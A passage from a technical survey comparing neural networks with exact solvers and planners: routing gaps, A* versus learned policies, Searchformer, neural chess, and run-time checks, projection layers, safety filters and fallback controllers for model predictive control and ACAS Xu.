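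The argument is convincing where a mask ensures legal answers and the problems stay similar. On truck-routing problems with 1,000 customers, ResizeCO took 13 seconds for the whole set and had an average gap of 2.76%, while the short run of HGS took 2.4 minutes and had an average gap of 2.44%. A dispatcher who constantly has to replan routes may reasonably prefer the faster answer.

The case for the networks is weaker when the problems change. LKH-3's shortest runs stayed between 0.08% and 0.14% from the reference at all three sizes, while the networks' gaps ranged from 0.2% to 25%. LKH-3's results are also experimental, and it might do poorly on some unusual map. But its users don't have to ask whether new problems resemble a training set, because LKH-3 isn't trained on one.

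The defence also doesn't help a firm that is replacing an exact solver and would lose the proof of optimality for every problem the solver finishes. If the firm can accept gaps of a few percent, a short run of a classical heuristic may be the better replacement. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) compared the energy use of two neural networks and the classical heuristic HGS on truck routing with 50 and 100 customers. Compared with running HGS for 10 seconds per problem, several versions of the networks saved enough energy to offset the energy used to train them. But shorter HGS runs also met the required average gap of 5%, and they used less energy than every network that met it.

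## Experiments on planning and search: valid plans, completeness and optimality

Any order of cities is a legal tour, so a routing network with a mask always produces a legal tour. In planning, a policy that makes only legal moves may still never reach the goal. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, for example, the worker can legally push a box into the wrong corner but can't get it out again.

### What A* guarantees and a policy does not

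A* is a classic search planner. To find the shortest route through a maze, it keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps still needed. The usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, which ignores walls and so is never too high. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list.

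Suppose the goal comes to the top of the list with a score of 10. Every other cell on the list has a score of at least 10, so no route through those cells can take fewer than 10 steps. The route found is therefore optimal. If the list runs out before the goal comes to the top, no route exists. A* is therefore complete, and it can also prove that a problem has no solution. But the search can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

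A policy without search chooses one action, carries it out and moves on. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which this solves a problem: the policy must have an action for every state it reaches before the goal, never enter a dead end, and never run forever. Failure does not show whether a plan exists. When the policy succeeds, a simple program can check the plan by replaying every move, so a user can still be sure that the plan is valid.

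Loops are the easiest failure to prevent, because a program can block any move to a state the policy has already visited. If there are finitely many states, every run then ends, but it may end in a state with no unvisited neighbours.

### Networks that imitate the search

In "Beyond A*", Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the whole A* search before giving the plan. The training text recorded each state that A* queued or explored, with the two parts of the state's score. The researchers then had the network generate many traces, kept the shorter ones that still ended in an optimal plan, and trained it further on those to produce Searchformer.

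The main test used 200 new Sokoban puzzles on a 7-by-7 grid with two boxes. A* had solved all of them optimally. The three networks in the table have 45 million parameters each.

| Network | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* trace, then plan | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 95.5% | 93.7% |

The networks had 64 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one to succeed. This is realistic, since a program can discard the invalid plans and keep the shortest valid one, but the user can't tell whether that plan is optimal. On the puzzles Searchformer solved optimally, its traces were 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Some of this reduction may come from lucky choices between states with equal scores, but a search that skips states scoring below the final plan's cost can't rule out a shorter plan through them.

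The test also left out the hardest puzzles. Some A* traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens (the word-like units a transformer processes), but Lehnert and colleagues kept only puzzles with traces of up to 10,000 because of limited memory. Every puzzle had a solution, so the test doesn't show what the network does when there is none. On mazes, networks that gave only the plan became much less accurate as the mazes grew, while those that wrote out the search stayed accurate. However, each network had trained on mazes of the same size as those in its test.

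Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, examined whether such networks carry out A*. They trained new networks on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells and tested them on five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while drunkard's-walk and Searchformer mazes can have loops. They also trained comparison networks on the same mazes and correct plans, but replaced each maze's A* trace with one from a different maze. The table gives the share of valid plans.

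| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | from other mazes | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer | correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer | from other mazes | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

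A* solves all of these mazes, but the network trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces solved none of the mazes that can have loops. Traces helped, since a network trained on Wilson mazes without them solved only 10% of new Wilson mazes. But traces from the wrong maze helped about as much or more, so the benefit can't come from carrying out the search.

When the second kind of network solved Searchformer mazes, about 19% of its valid plans came after a trace that broke the rules of A*, for instance by exploring a wall. A trace therefore can't be trusted as a certificate. Replaying a trace to confirm that it is a complete and correct A* search would prove the plan optimal, but this takes about as much work as running A*.

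Accuracy also fell on harder mazes. One network was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those with 4,000 to 4,500. Valmeekam and colleagues did not check whether the plans were optimal, but in a maze without loops, any valid route that never revisits a cell is the shortest.

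### Keeping the memory outside the network

A network copies a procedure much better when it has to carry out only one step at a time. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) keep the list of remaining instructions in an external memory. The network reads one instruction, writes any new instructions and actions, and indicates which instruction comes next.

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers on two puzzles with 5 to 40 objects. In Blocksworld, a robot rearranges stacked blocks. In the pancake puzzle, the goal is to sort a stack by size, and the only move is to flip the top part of the stack. With 500 training problems for each size, the networks solved all 50 new problems of every size. Futuhi and Sturtevant then tested all 40,320 starting orders of eight pancakes. The goal is always the same and the network's output is deterministic, so this covered every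 problem of that size. The network reached the goal every time, so it is provably complete for eight pancakes. Its only flaw was that it flipped the smallest pancake twice unnecessarily when the stack was already sorted.

The Blocksworld procedure isn't optimal. It unstacks the blocks onto the table and then builds the goal, so it may take apart a tall tower to move one block. A perfect copy would also be complete, but it would still produce plans longer than necessary.

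The same design also ran depth-first search, a general method that follows one path until it gets stuck, then returns to the last junction and tries another. An ordinary program kept the stack of positions to return to, and the network produced the possible next positions. The system failed in one of 450 searches, on a 31-by-31 maze. Exact depth-first search never fails on a finite maze, so a single wrong step by the network was enough to lose completeness, even though the program stored the stack perfectly.

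### Learning to guess and backtrack

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a network to do its own backtracking and tested it mainly on Sudoku. The network first fills in every cell that simple rules determine, then guesses a digit and continues. If the guess leads to a contradiction, it writes a dead-end marker and tries another digit in the same cell.

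The network solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles. The best earlier network scored 92.6% after training on the same kind of puzzle. A transformer that used seven solving techniques but could not guess scored about 67%, but it was trained on a different selection of puzzles. The guess-and-backtrack method also solved 99% of problems in 1-in-3 SAT, an NP-complete puzzle in which exactly one of the three entries in each clause must be true.

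Backtracking would be complete if the bookkeeping were exact, because it would eventually try every possibility. Here the network itself applies the rules, detects contradictions and tracks the remaining guesses. If it wrongly marks a branch as a dead end, it can discard the only one that contains the solution. A run also stops at a maximum length. Backtracking therefore raises the success rate but doesn't restore completeness, so a failed run doesn't prove that a puzzle has no solution. A filled-in grid is still easy to check against the rows, columns and boxes.

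A simpler version allows one guess and starts again if that guess fails. If p is the total probability the network gives to guesses that lead to a solution, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, and Giannoulis and colleagues trained the network to make this number small. It needed a median of 1.5 guesses and solved 99.8% of random puzzles. As long as p is above zero and the network applies the rules correctly, enough restarts will almost certainly solve any puzzle that needs only one guess. This version can never solve the few puzzles that need two guesses.

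### Policies for whole planning domains

Some policies can be applied to every problem in a domain, such as Blocksworld with any number of blocks. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Learning for Planning*, trace deep-learning work on such policies to ASNets, graph networks that output actions directly. Such a policy runs in time proportional to the length of its plan, but Chen and colleagues note that it has no completeness guarantee unless it is combined with search.

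Researchers often give up optimality from the start. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) points out that many planning domains have no optimal general policy.

Completeness is sometimes provable for every size, as in an example from Bonet and Geffner. The goal is to clear block A, and n is the number of blocks above it. The policy has two rules:

1. If the robot's hand is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block from above A.
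2. If the hand holds a block, put it down somewhere that isn't above A.

The robot always has a legal move, because it can pick up the top block of the pile and put it on the table. Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the robot can undo any move. The run must also end, because n falls with every pick-up and never rises. The policy therefore works for any number of blocks. If the second rule let the robot put a block anywhere, it could keep putting the same block back above A forever.

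Bonet and Geffner learn rules of this kind from a planner's example plans, using a method that guarantees termination for problems of any size. The method adds examples until the policy also avoids dead ends and never lacks an action on the training problems. Showing that these two properties hold for all problems requires analysing the rules by hand, which is feasible for two readable rules but not for thousands of network weights.

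The best recent neural policy was trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines this policy with a limited lookahead. At each decision, a small search explores only states that contain some new fact, and the network chooses which of them to jump to. The table compares this policy with one that chooses single actions and with LAMA, a classical planner that had an hour and 90 gigabytes of memory per problem. The problems come from a 2023 planning competition.

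| Domain | Problems | Single-action policy | Policy with lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 90 | 74 | 86 | 72 |
| Rovers | 90 | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Sokoban | 90 | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains | 900 | 519 | 668 | 586 |

In Blocksworld, the policy trained on problems with at most 20 blocks and solved problems with up to 488. LAMA would need far more time or memory to solve many of the problems it missed, so a guarantee of eventually finding a plan was of little use for those problems. The policies' totals are somewhat inflated because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five saved versions of each policy and reported the best result.

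The policies did worst in Sokoban and Floortile, where one wrong action can make the goal unreachable. Both policies had a rule against revisiting states, which prevents loops but not dead ends. Spanner also has dead ends, since the worker can't go back for a spanner it has passed, but a policy can avoid them by simply picking up each spanner on the way.

### Testing policies for bugs

Fixed test sets can hide the size at which a policy starts to fail. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained graph networks to imitate an optimal planner on small problems in nine domains. For each problem size, they generated random problems until they knew the success rate to within a chosen margin of error. In Blocksworld, the success rate declined gradually as problems grew. The competition test set had large gaps between sizes, and the success rate at most sizes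 was either 0% or 100%.

The method of choosing a saved network strongly affected how well the policy handled larger problems. Gros and colleagues picked two versions from the same training run, one by its success on a fixed set of validation problems and the other by its success on progressively larger ones. In Blocksworld, the first kept its success rate above the chosen threshold up to 24 objects and the second up to 59. In Logistics, the limits were 15 and 29. An engineer who measures only imitation error, or tests only small problems, could easily deploy the worse version.

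A failure is a bug only if the problem has a solution. Checking this can take a lot of computation, and Gros and colleagues left out Sokoban because its generator kept stopping at unsolvable puzzles. A tester can avoid running a complete planner by making a problem easier in a way that can't invalidate a plan. Suppose a policy delivers all its parcels when the truck has 10 litres of fuel but fails when it has 20. The first plan would also have worked with 20 litres, so the failure is a bug. Like the attacks on routing networks, this method uses a known answer to one problem to judge the answer to another. It can find bugs, but showing that none remain requires a proof, such as one based on abstraction.

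### Several robots at once

When many robots share a warehouse, a central planner can search for a joint plan, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) instead uses imitation alone to train a single policy that each robot runs for itself. With only 2 million parameters, the policy clearly outperformed other learned solvers in a wide range of settings. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) continues this line of work.

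A policy can outperform other learned solvers and still be incomplete. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor with a passing bay behind each of them. If both run the same deterministic policy and have mirror-image views, both back into their bays, both come out, and they meet again. They never collide, but neither reaches its goal. A complete joint planner would send only one robot into a bay. Random choices would eventually break the symmetry, but in a crowded warehouse they may create another blockage.

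### Chess without search

In chess, the teacher itself is inexact. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each, would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. In play, a program picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

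The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and the teacher 2711, which gives the network an expected score of about 9% against its teacher. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated 2935, so the teacher's estimates were also far from perfect.

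A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and almost no history. The best move can depend on which positions have already occurred, and training on single positions can't teach the network to account for this. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets the predicted chance of winning to 50% for any move that would cause a draw by repetition. This keeps the network from completing a repetition by mistake, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

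The other weakness would remain even if every prediction were accurate. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the training data recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the mate would take. In one game, the network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. That move also wins, but at the next turn the network may switch to a different winning plan, and then to another. It sometimes drew or lost such games, because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake.

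In a shortest-route problem, each step has a length, so the remaining distance in the Bellman recursion falls with every optimal step, and choosing the action with the shortest total distance always leads towards the goal. In chess, the chance of winning with perfect play is 100% in every won position, whether mate is three moves away or fifty, so even a player who knew it exactly could move a piece back and forth for a long time. To guarantee progress, the player needs a number that falls with each move, such as the number of moves to mate.

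Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by using the solver during play. If the network predicts a chance of winning above 99% for each of its top five moves, the program checks this with Stockfish and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The network can then finish won games more reliably, but only while Stockfish is available.

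## Tests of run-time checks, repairs and fallback controllers

A controller without an onboard solver can still check the network's proposal at every step and fall back on an older plan if the proposal fails.

### A plan in reserve

Hose, Köhler and colleagues developed this design for MPC in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*. Their network outputs the inputs for the whole horizon, because a single input would not be enough to check. At each step, the controller works as follows:

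1. Measure the state and let the network propose a plan.
2. Simulate the plan with the model. The plan is feasible if all inputs and predicted states obey the limits and the last state lies in the terminal set.
3. If the plan is feasible, compare its cost with that of the reserve plan and choose the cheaper one. Otherwise choose the reserve plan.
4. Apply the first input of the chosen plan.
5. Drop that input and add one action from the simple backup controller at the end. The result is the new reserve plan.

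The reserve plan is the shifted plan from the proof for ordinary MPC, but this controller stores it and sometimes carries it out. Step 3 never selects an infeasible plan, and if the model is exact, shifting a feasible plan gives another feasible one. By induction, a controller that starts with a feasible plan always has one, however bad the network is.

The cost comparison makes the system converge. Suppose the chosen plan costs 100 and its first step costs 10. As in ordinary MPC, the new reserve plan costs at most 90, and the network's next plan can replace the reserve only if it costs no more. All the steps together therefore cost at most 100, so the cost per step must shrink towards zero. Since every step spent away from the target has a positive cost, the state approaches the target.

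Hose and colleagues tested the design on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter has ten state variables, and a wall stands 14.5 centimetres beyond its target. They trained the quadcopter's network on 9.6 million solved problems.

| | Stirred tank | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Test states where the network's plan was feasible | 99% | 72% |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
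| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps in which the reserve plan acted | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Time per decision, with the check | 0.08 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Average time per decision, solver | 0.43 s | 1.6 s |

In one quadcopter flight, the quadcopter hit the wall after about a second when the network controlled it alone. With the check, the controller used the reserve plan for three steps and the quadcopter avoided the wall. The 100% figures confirm the theorem but add little to it, because the simulated quadcopter followed exactly the model used in the check.

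The quadcopter used the reserve plan in only 8.16% of its steps, although 28% of the network's plans for test states were infeasible. The test states covered the whole operating region, while the quadcopter probably spent most of its flight time near the target, where planning is easier. In the steps that used the reserve plan, the network's plan had broken a state limit in 72.5% of cases and had a higher cost in 40.6% (some plans did both).

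In the tank test, the run-time check rejected the learned policy's output in almost half of the steps, and the reserve plan was used instead. Cost was a reason for 99.9% of these rejections and a broken limit for only 0.2%, so a high fallback rate does not necessarily indicate danger.

The roughly 7,500-fold speed-up on the quadcopter depends heavily on the solver's settings. Hose and colleagues attribute the solver's many iterations partly to the terminal constraint and partly to the lack of a warm start (a good first guess). In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) used the same solver software on a quadcopter benchmark taken from Hose and colleagues, and it needed only 22 milliseconds on average. Their network with a check was about 60 times faster than that.

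The guarantee requires a safe plan at the start. A machine at rest in a safe position has an obvious one, and for a known starting state engineers can run the solver in advance. Otherwise, they can use the network's first plan if it passes the check, which happens for 72% of random quadcopter states. The guarantee also doesn't cover optimality, because the chosen plan's objective value can keep falling while staying well above the minimum.

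### How much the network contributes

Clement and colleagues tested a later version of the design on four simulated systems: a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm that reaches into a shelf. They trained their networks directly on the control objective instead of on a solver's answers.

With the original cost test, the controller used only 35.7% of the network's plans for the vehicle and 4.4% of those for the arm. Near the target, both the network's plan and the reserve plan have costs close to zero, so a tiny numerical difference is enough to reject the network's plan. Clement and colleagues therefore allowed the network's plan to have a slightly higher cost than the reserve plan, by up to 90% of the previous step's cost and never more than 0.01. The cost of the chosen plan still falls by at least a tenth of each step's cost, so the convergence proof holds.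 The controller then used 98.3% of the network's plans for the vehicle and 97.1% for the arm.

Without the check, the networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. With it, all 3,000 runs for each network obeyed the limits and reached the target, but so did runs that used the reserve plan alone. When the solver supplied that plan, following it to the end and then using the backup controller gave a cost at most 1.59% higher than solving a new problem at every step. To see whether the network could improve a worse plan, Clement and colleagues also started from one computed with a penalty on control effort 100 times too large. The table gives the average extra cost compared with the solver.

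| System | Reserve plan alone, good start | Reserve plan alone, poor start | With the network, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.59% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 0.05% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 0.04% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 0.00% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

When the existing plan was good, the network made almost no difference, and on the arm it raised the extra cost from 0.00% to 0.26%. When the plan was poor, the network removed most of the extra cost. Safety in this design comes entirely from the reserve plan and the check.

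The proof also assumes that the backup controller keeps the system inside the terminal set. Clement and colleagues established this for the vehicle and the arm. For the quadcopter and the chain, they checked only dense samples of states, so the guarantees for those two systems are conditional on this assumption.

### Forcing the output into the allowed set

A projection layer repairs an illegal output by replacing it with the nearest legal one. If a motor accepts values between −1 and 1 and the network outputs 1.2, the layer returns 1. When many limits depend on each other, finding the nearest legal point is itself an optimisation problem, though usually an easier one than the original.

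*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for convex sets, in which every point on a straight line between two legal points is also legal. Its layer treats the legal set as the overlap of two simpler sets and projects onto each in turn. In a small MPC example, the objective value of the network's plans was on average 0.02% worse than the solver's, and the plans met every constraint to within 0.001 in all 1,000 tests. The layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, so it satisfies equations exactly (apart from rounding) but inequalities only approximately.

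Obstacles make the legal set non-convex. A robot can pass on the left or right of an obstacle, but the point halfway between is inside it. One way to handle such constraints is to replace them with straight-line approximations, correct the network's output, and repeat. Suppose the limit is y² ≤ 1 and the network outputs y = 2. The square is too large by 3 and its slope there is 4, so the first correction subtracts 3/4 and gives 1.25. The next two give 1.025 and 1.0003, so the violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

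*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with shortened corrections, so that constraints already satisfied don't block progress on the others. Violations provably shrink exponentially if the constraints are smooth enough and the corrections can't get stuck at a point that violates them. In a test with a wheeled robot and an obstacle, the method corrected each plan 500 times. Over 100 starting positions, the plans' objective values were higher (worse) than the solver's by 1.4% on average and 18% in the worst case. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006, compared with 0.045 for a network trained only with penalties for violations. The planned states also deviated from the robot's equations of motion by up to 0.058, so the robot would not follow every plan exactly.

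Each correction takes longer when there are many constraints. Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, therefore skip inequalities that are far from their limits. On a power grid with 118 connection points, their layer used an average of 21.5 of the 372 line-flow limits in each round. After 100 rounds, its answers cost 0.18% more than the solver's on average, and its violations were comparable to those of the full method after 500 rounds. The full method's largest inequality violation was 0.026. Each answer took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 11.4 seconds for the solver, but the network handled 200 problems at once on a graphics processor while the solver handled them one at a time on two ordinary processor cores.

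When the layer used all the limits but only 100 rounds, all 200 of its answers were cheaper than the solver's, a sign that they broke constraints. An engineer who compared only costs would have chosen this version. The theorem on shrinking violations doesn't establish whether the answers meet the constraints, because its assumptions do not directly cover this grid problem.

Layers for simpler constraints can also fail. *CAffNet* (2026) describes a test in which HardNet, the predecessor of HardNet++, broke constraints near two input values.

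A projection layer enforces constraints only on the output it corrects. If that output is a single action, a car moving at full speed a metre from a wall receives a legal braking command and still crashes. Projecting a whole plan that must end in a terminal set can prevent the crash, if a legal plan still exists.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a complete safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the network's. If the network's action can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter works with networks that output only one action, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running. Hose and colleagues point out that such a problem has no limit on its worst-case computing time.

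*Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, saves computation by first simulating the policy with the planned footholds and searching for others only if the simulation predicts a violation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used a filter to correct a learned planner for a drifting car. The filter reduced the car's average heading error by 41.7% and its average distance from the path by 26.0%. The filtered planner also needed 3.6 times less computation on average than a model predictive control (MPC) planner. The learned planner was trained by reinforcement learning, but a filter of this kind does not depend on how the policy was trained.

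Other filters are too slow for their task. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) took about 0.04 seconds per decision on a pendulum, but 10 seconds or more on a simulated drone.

Staying close to the network's top-ranked action can also be a poor goal for a filter. If the policy has learned two ways around an obstacle and ranks the blocked one first, the filter may have to intervene repeatedly. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore accounts for all the policy's alternatives. In one of its test scenarios, the unfiltered policy went right, its top-ranked option, and collided after about five seconds.

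Another type of filter needs less computation and checks only the next moment. It uses a barrier function, whose value is positive in safe states and zero at their edge, and blocks actions that would reduce this value too quickly. For a car approaching a wall, the function could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned barrier function on a real vehicle with a human driver. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), kept the car on the track and took about 3 milliseconds per decision. However, a learned barrier function needs its own proof, because an error in it could let an unsafe action through.

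A learned component is less risky if it affects only the size of the interventions. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) keeps the original barrier condition and adds a network that estimates how much intervention will be needed later. Adding the network halved the average intervention effort across 100 collision-avoidance tests. If the estimate is wrong, the interventions may be larger than necessary, but the safety proof still holds.

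### Switching to a verified controller

A Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the complex controller's next action. If not, the simple controller takes over. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes safety filters as having the same three parts (a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule) and notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the switching rule.

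The switching rule has to allow for delay. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and the verified controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the network can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for another 0.1 seconds before the brakes act, the monitor must switch when the wall is still about 28 metres away. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the distance rises to about 39 metres, so a slower monitor leaves the network less room to operate.

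The hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, also switches to a trusted controller, the original table. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, they used verification tools to try to prove that the networks give only advice that the table gives at one of the corners. The system kept the table's entries for the boxes where the proof failed. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in one of those boxes, and uses the table if it does and the networks if it doesn't.

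The full problem had almost 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced it to 304,000 by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considering only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. A fast approximate tool took about 15 minutes for each design, and slower exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. The retained part of the table was less than a megabyte.

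The proof shows that the hybrid system follows the table. It would rule out near-collisions between aircraft, like those Bak and Tran found with networks alone, only if the table itself avoids them.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses a simpler test for HCAS and VCAS, the open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advice. The researchers ran the networks on every grid state and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

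| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Time per decision on a workstation | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

A table of corrections is always available and quick to consult, so this fallback can't be left without an action, as a planner can. However, the table can be very large. VCAS has about 36 million grid states, so a 2.2% error rate means roughly 800,000 corrections. More compact storage could reduce the whole VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, but the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

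The guarantee also covers only the grid states. In use, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid state, whereas the original table interpolates between grid states, so their advice may differ at states off the grid. The proof by Damour and colleagues avoids this gap because it covers every state within a box.

### When the fallback fails

Hose and colleagues proved that a reserve plan is always available, but the proof assumes an exact model. Suppose the model is x′ = 1.2x + u and x must not exceed 1. At x = 1, a reserve plan with u = −0.2 keeps the state exactly at the limit. If the true coefficient of x is 1.3, the next state is 1.1, above the limit. The algorithm would not detect this in advance, because it checks only the network's plan and assumes the reserve plan is safe. Robust MPC can provide a margin for such errors, but it reduces the operating region. A new obstacle causes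 the same problem, because the controller checked the reserve plan before the obstacle appeared.

Measurement errors also mean that the next state no longer matches the plan. When Clement and colleagues added noise of up to 1 milliradian to the arm's joint angles and 1 milliradian per second to their speeds, the solver's success rate fell by 49 percentage points. The network without the check kept its success rate of 91.3% with ten times as much noise. They did not report results under noise for the network with the check, and their guarantee doesn't cover this case. A controller that requires a feasible plan might reject many good actions because of small measurement errors.

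The delay is easier to bound for a reserve plan than for an optimiser. In the design of Hose and colleagues, each decision takes one run of the network and one simulation over a fixed number of steps. In Clement and colleagues' robot arm test, a decision with the check averaged 0.38 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The solver averaged 35 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 270, so a few of its decisions must have taken far longer than the average. The solver also failed to complete 0.5% of the runs on the chain of masses, while the controller with the reserve plan completed all of them.

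Frequent switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, (x, y). The first controller changes it to (2y, 0), and the second changes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings the state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if they take turns, starting with the second, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), and the nonzero number keeps doubling at each step.

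Designers can prevent this by making the fallback stay in control for a minimum time, or by requiring a single measure of progress to fall whichever controller acts. The cost test of Hose and colleagues uses the second method, so the controller can alternate between the network's plans and reserve plans any number of times and still converge. A Simplex design that checks only whether the next action is safe lacks this protection, so it may keep the car away from the wall but alternate between braking and accelerating.

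### How often fallbacks act in unfamiliar conditions

An intervention can cause distribution shift. In the robot experiments of *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier-function filter often pushed the robot off its usual path when a person came near. The policy had not learned what to do in the resulting states and struggled to recover, so it failed more often. A different filter that only slowed the robot along its intended path kept the policy in familiar states, and the robot broke no safety constraints. Its check was also faster, taking 0.20 milliseconds compared with 0.64. Training a distilled policy on the states the filter produces, as DAgger would, might reduce the problem.

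Average fallback rates can mislead even without any shift. The 99.65% for HCAS is an average that weights every grid state equally, but real encounters visit some states more often than others. Damour and colleagues found that their networks agreed with the table less often when the intruder was close. The system may therefore rely on the table more often in dangerous encounters than it does on average across the grid.

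The share of actions that a filter changes also varies greatly between tasks. The uncertainty-aware filter that was too slow for the drone changed at least 80% of the drone's actions, a larger share than on the pendulum. Many of these changes may have been small, because the filter searches for the smallest acceptable correction.

Neither Hose and colleagues nor Clement and colleagues measured how the fallback rate changes when the network receives states unlike its training data. However, the runs with the reserve plan alone show what happens when the controller rejects every proposal. The machine stayed within its limits and reached the target, at an average extra cost of up to 1.59% with a good starting plan and up to 71% with a poor one. These figures apply if the model behind the reserve plan is still accurate, which it may not be if the load or the wind has changed.

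## Tests and proofs for networks placed inside exact algorithms

A run-time check with a fallback can keep a machine safe, but it doesn't make the answer optimal. Engineers who need optimality can keep the exact solver and let a network choose only the order in which it searches. In the three-job example, once branch and bound has found the schedule with an objective value of 19, it can discard every schedule that starts with the 7-hour job. If it tries the 7-hour job first, it evaluates schedules with values of 28 and 29 before it finds anything better. Both search orders give the same answer and the same proof that it is optimal.

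The proof still holds as long as the solver discards an option only when a valid bound or a contradiction rules it out, and eventually tries every other option. Bad predictions from the network can then slow the solver down but can't make its answer wrong. The delay can be very long, though, and such a solver lacks the predictable running time of a distilled policy.

### Learned branching

Branch and bound often has to choose which variable to split a problem on. If a relaxed solution sends 0.4 of a truck to a customer, for example, the solver can create one part in which the truck goes there and another in which it doesn't. Usually many variables have fractional values. Strong branching solves the relaxed problem for both parts of every possible split and picks the variable that raises the two lower bounds most. This usually keeps the search small, but each choice is slow.

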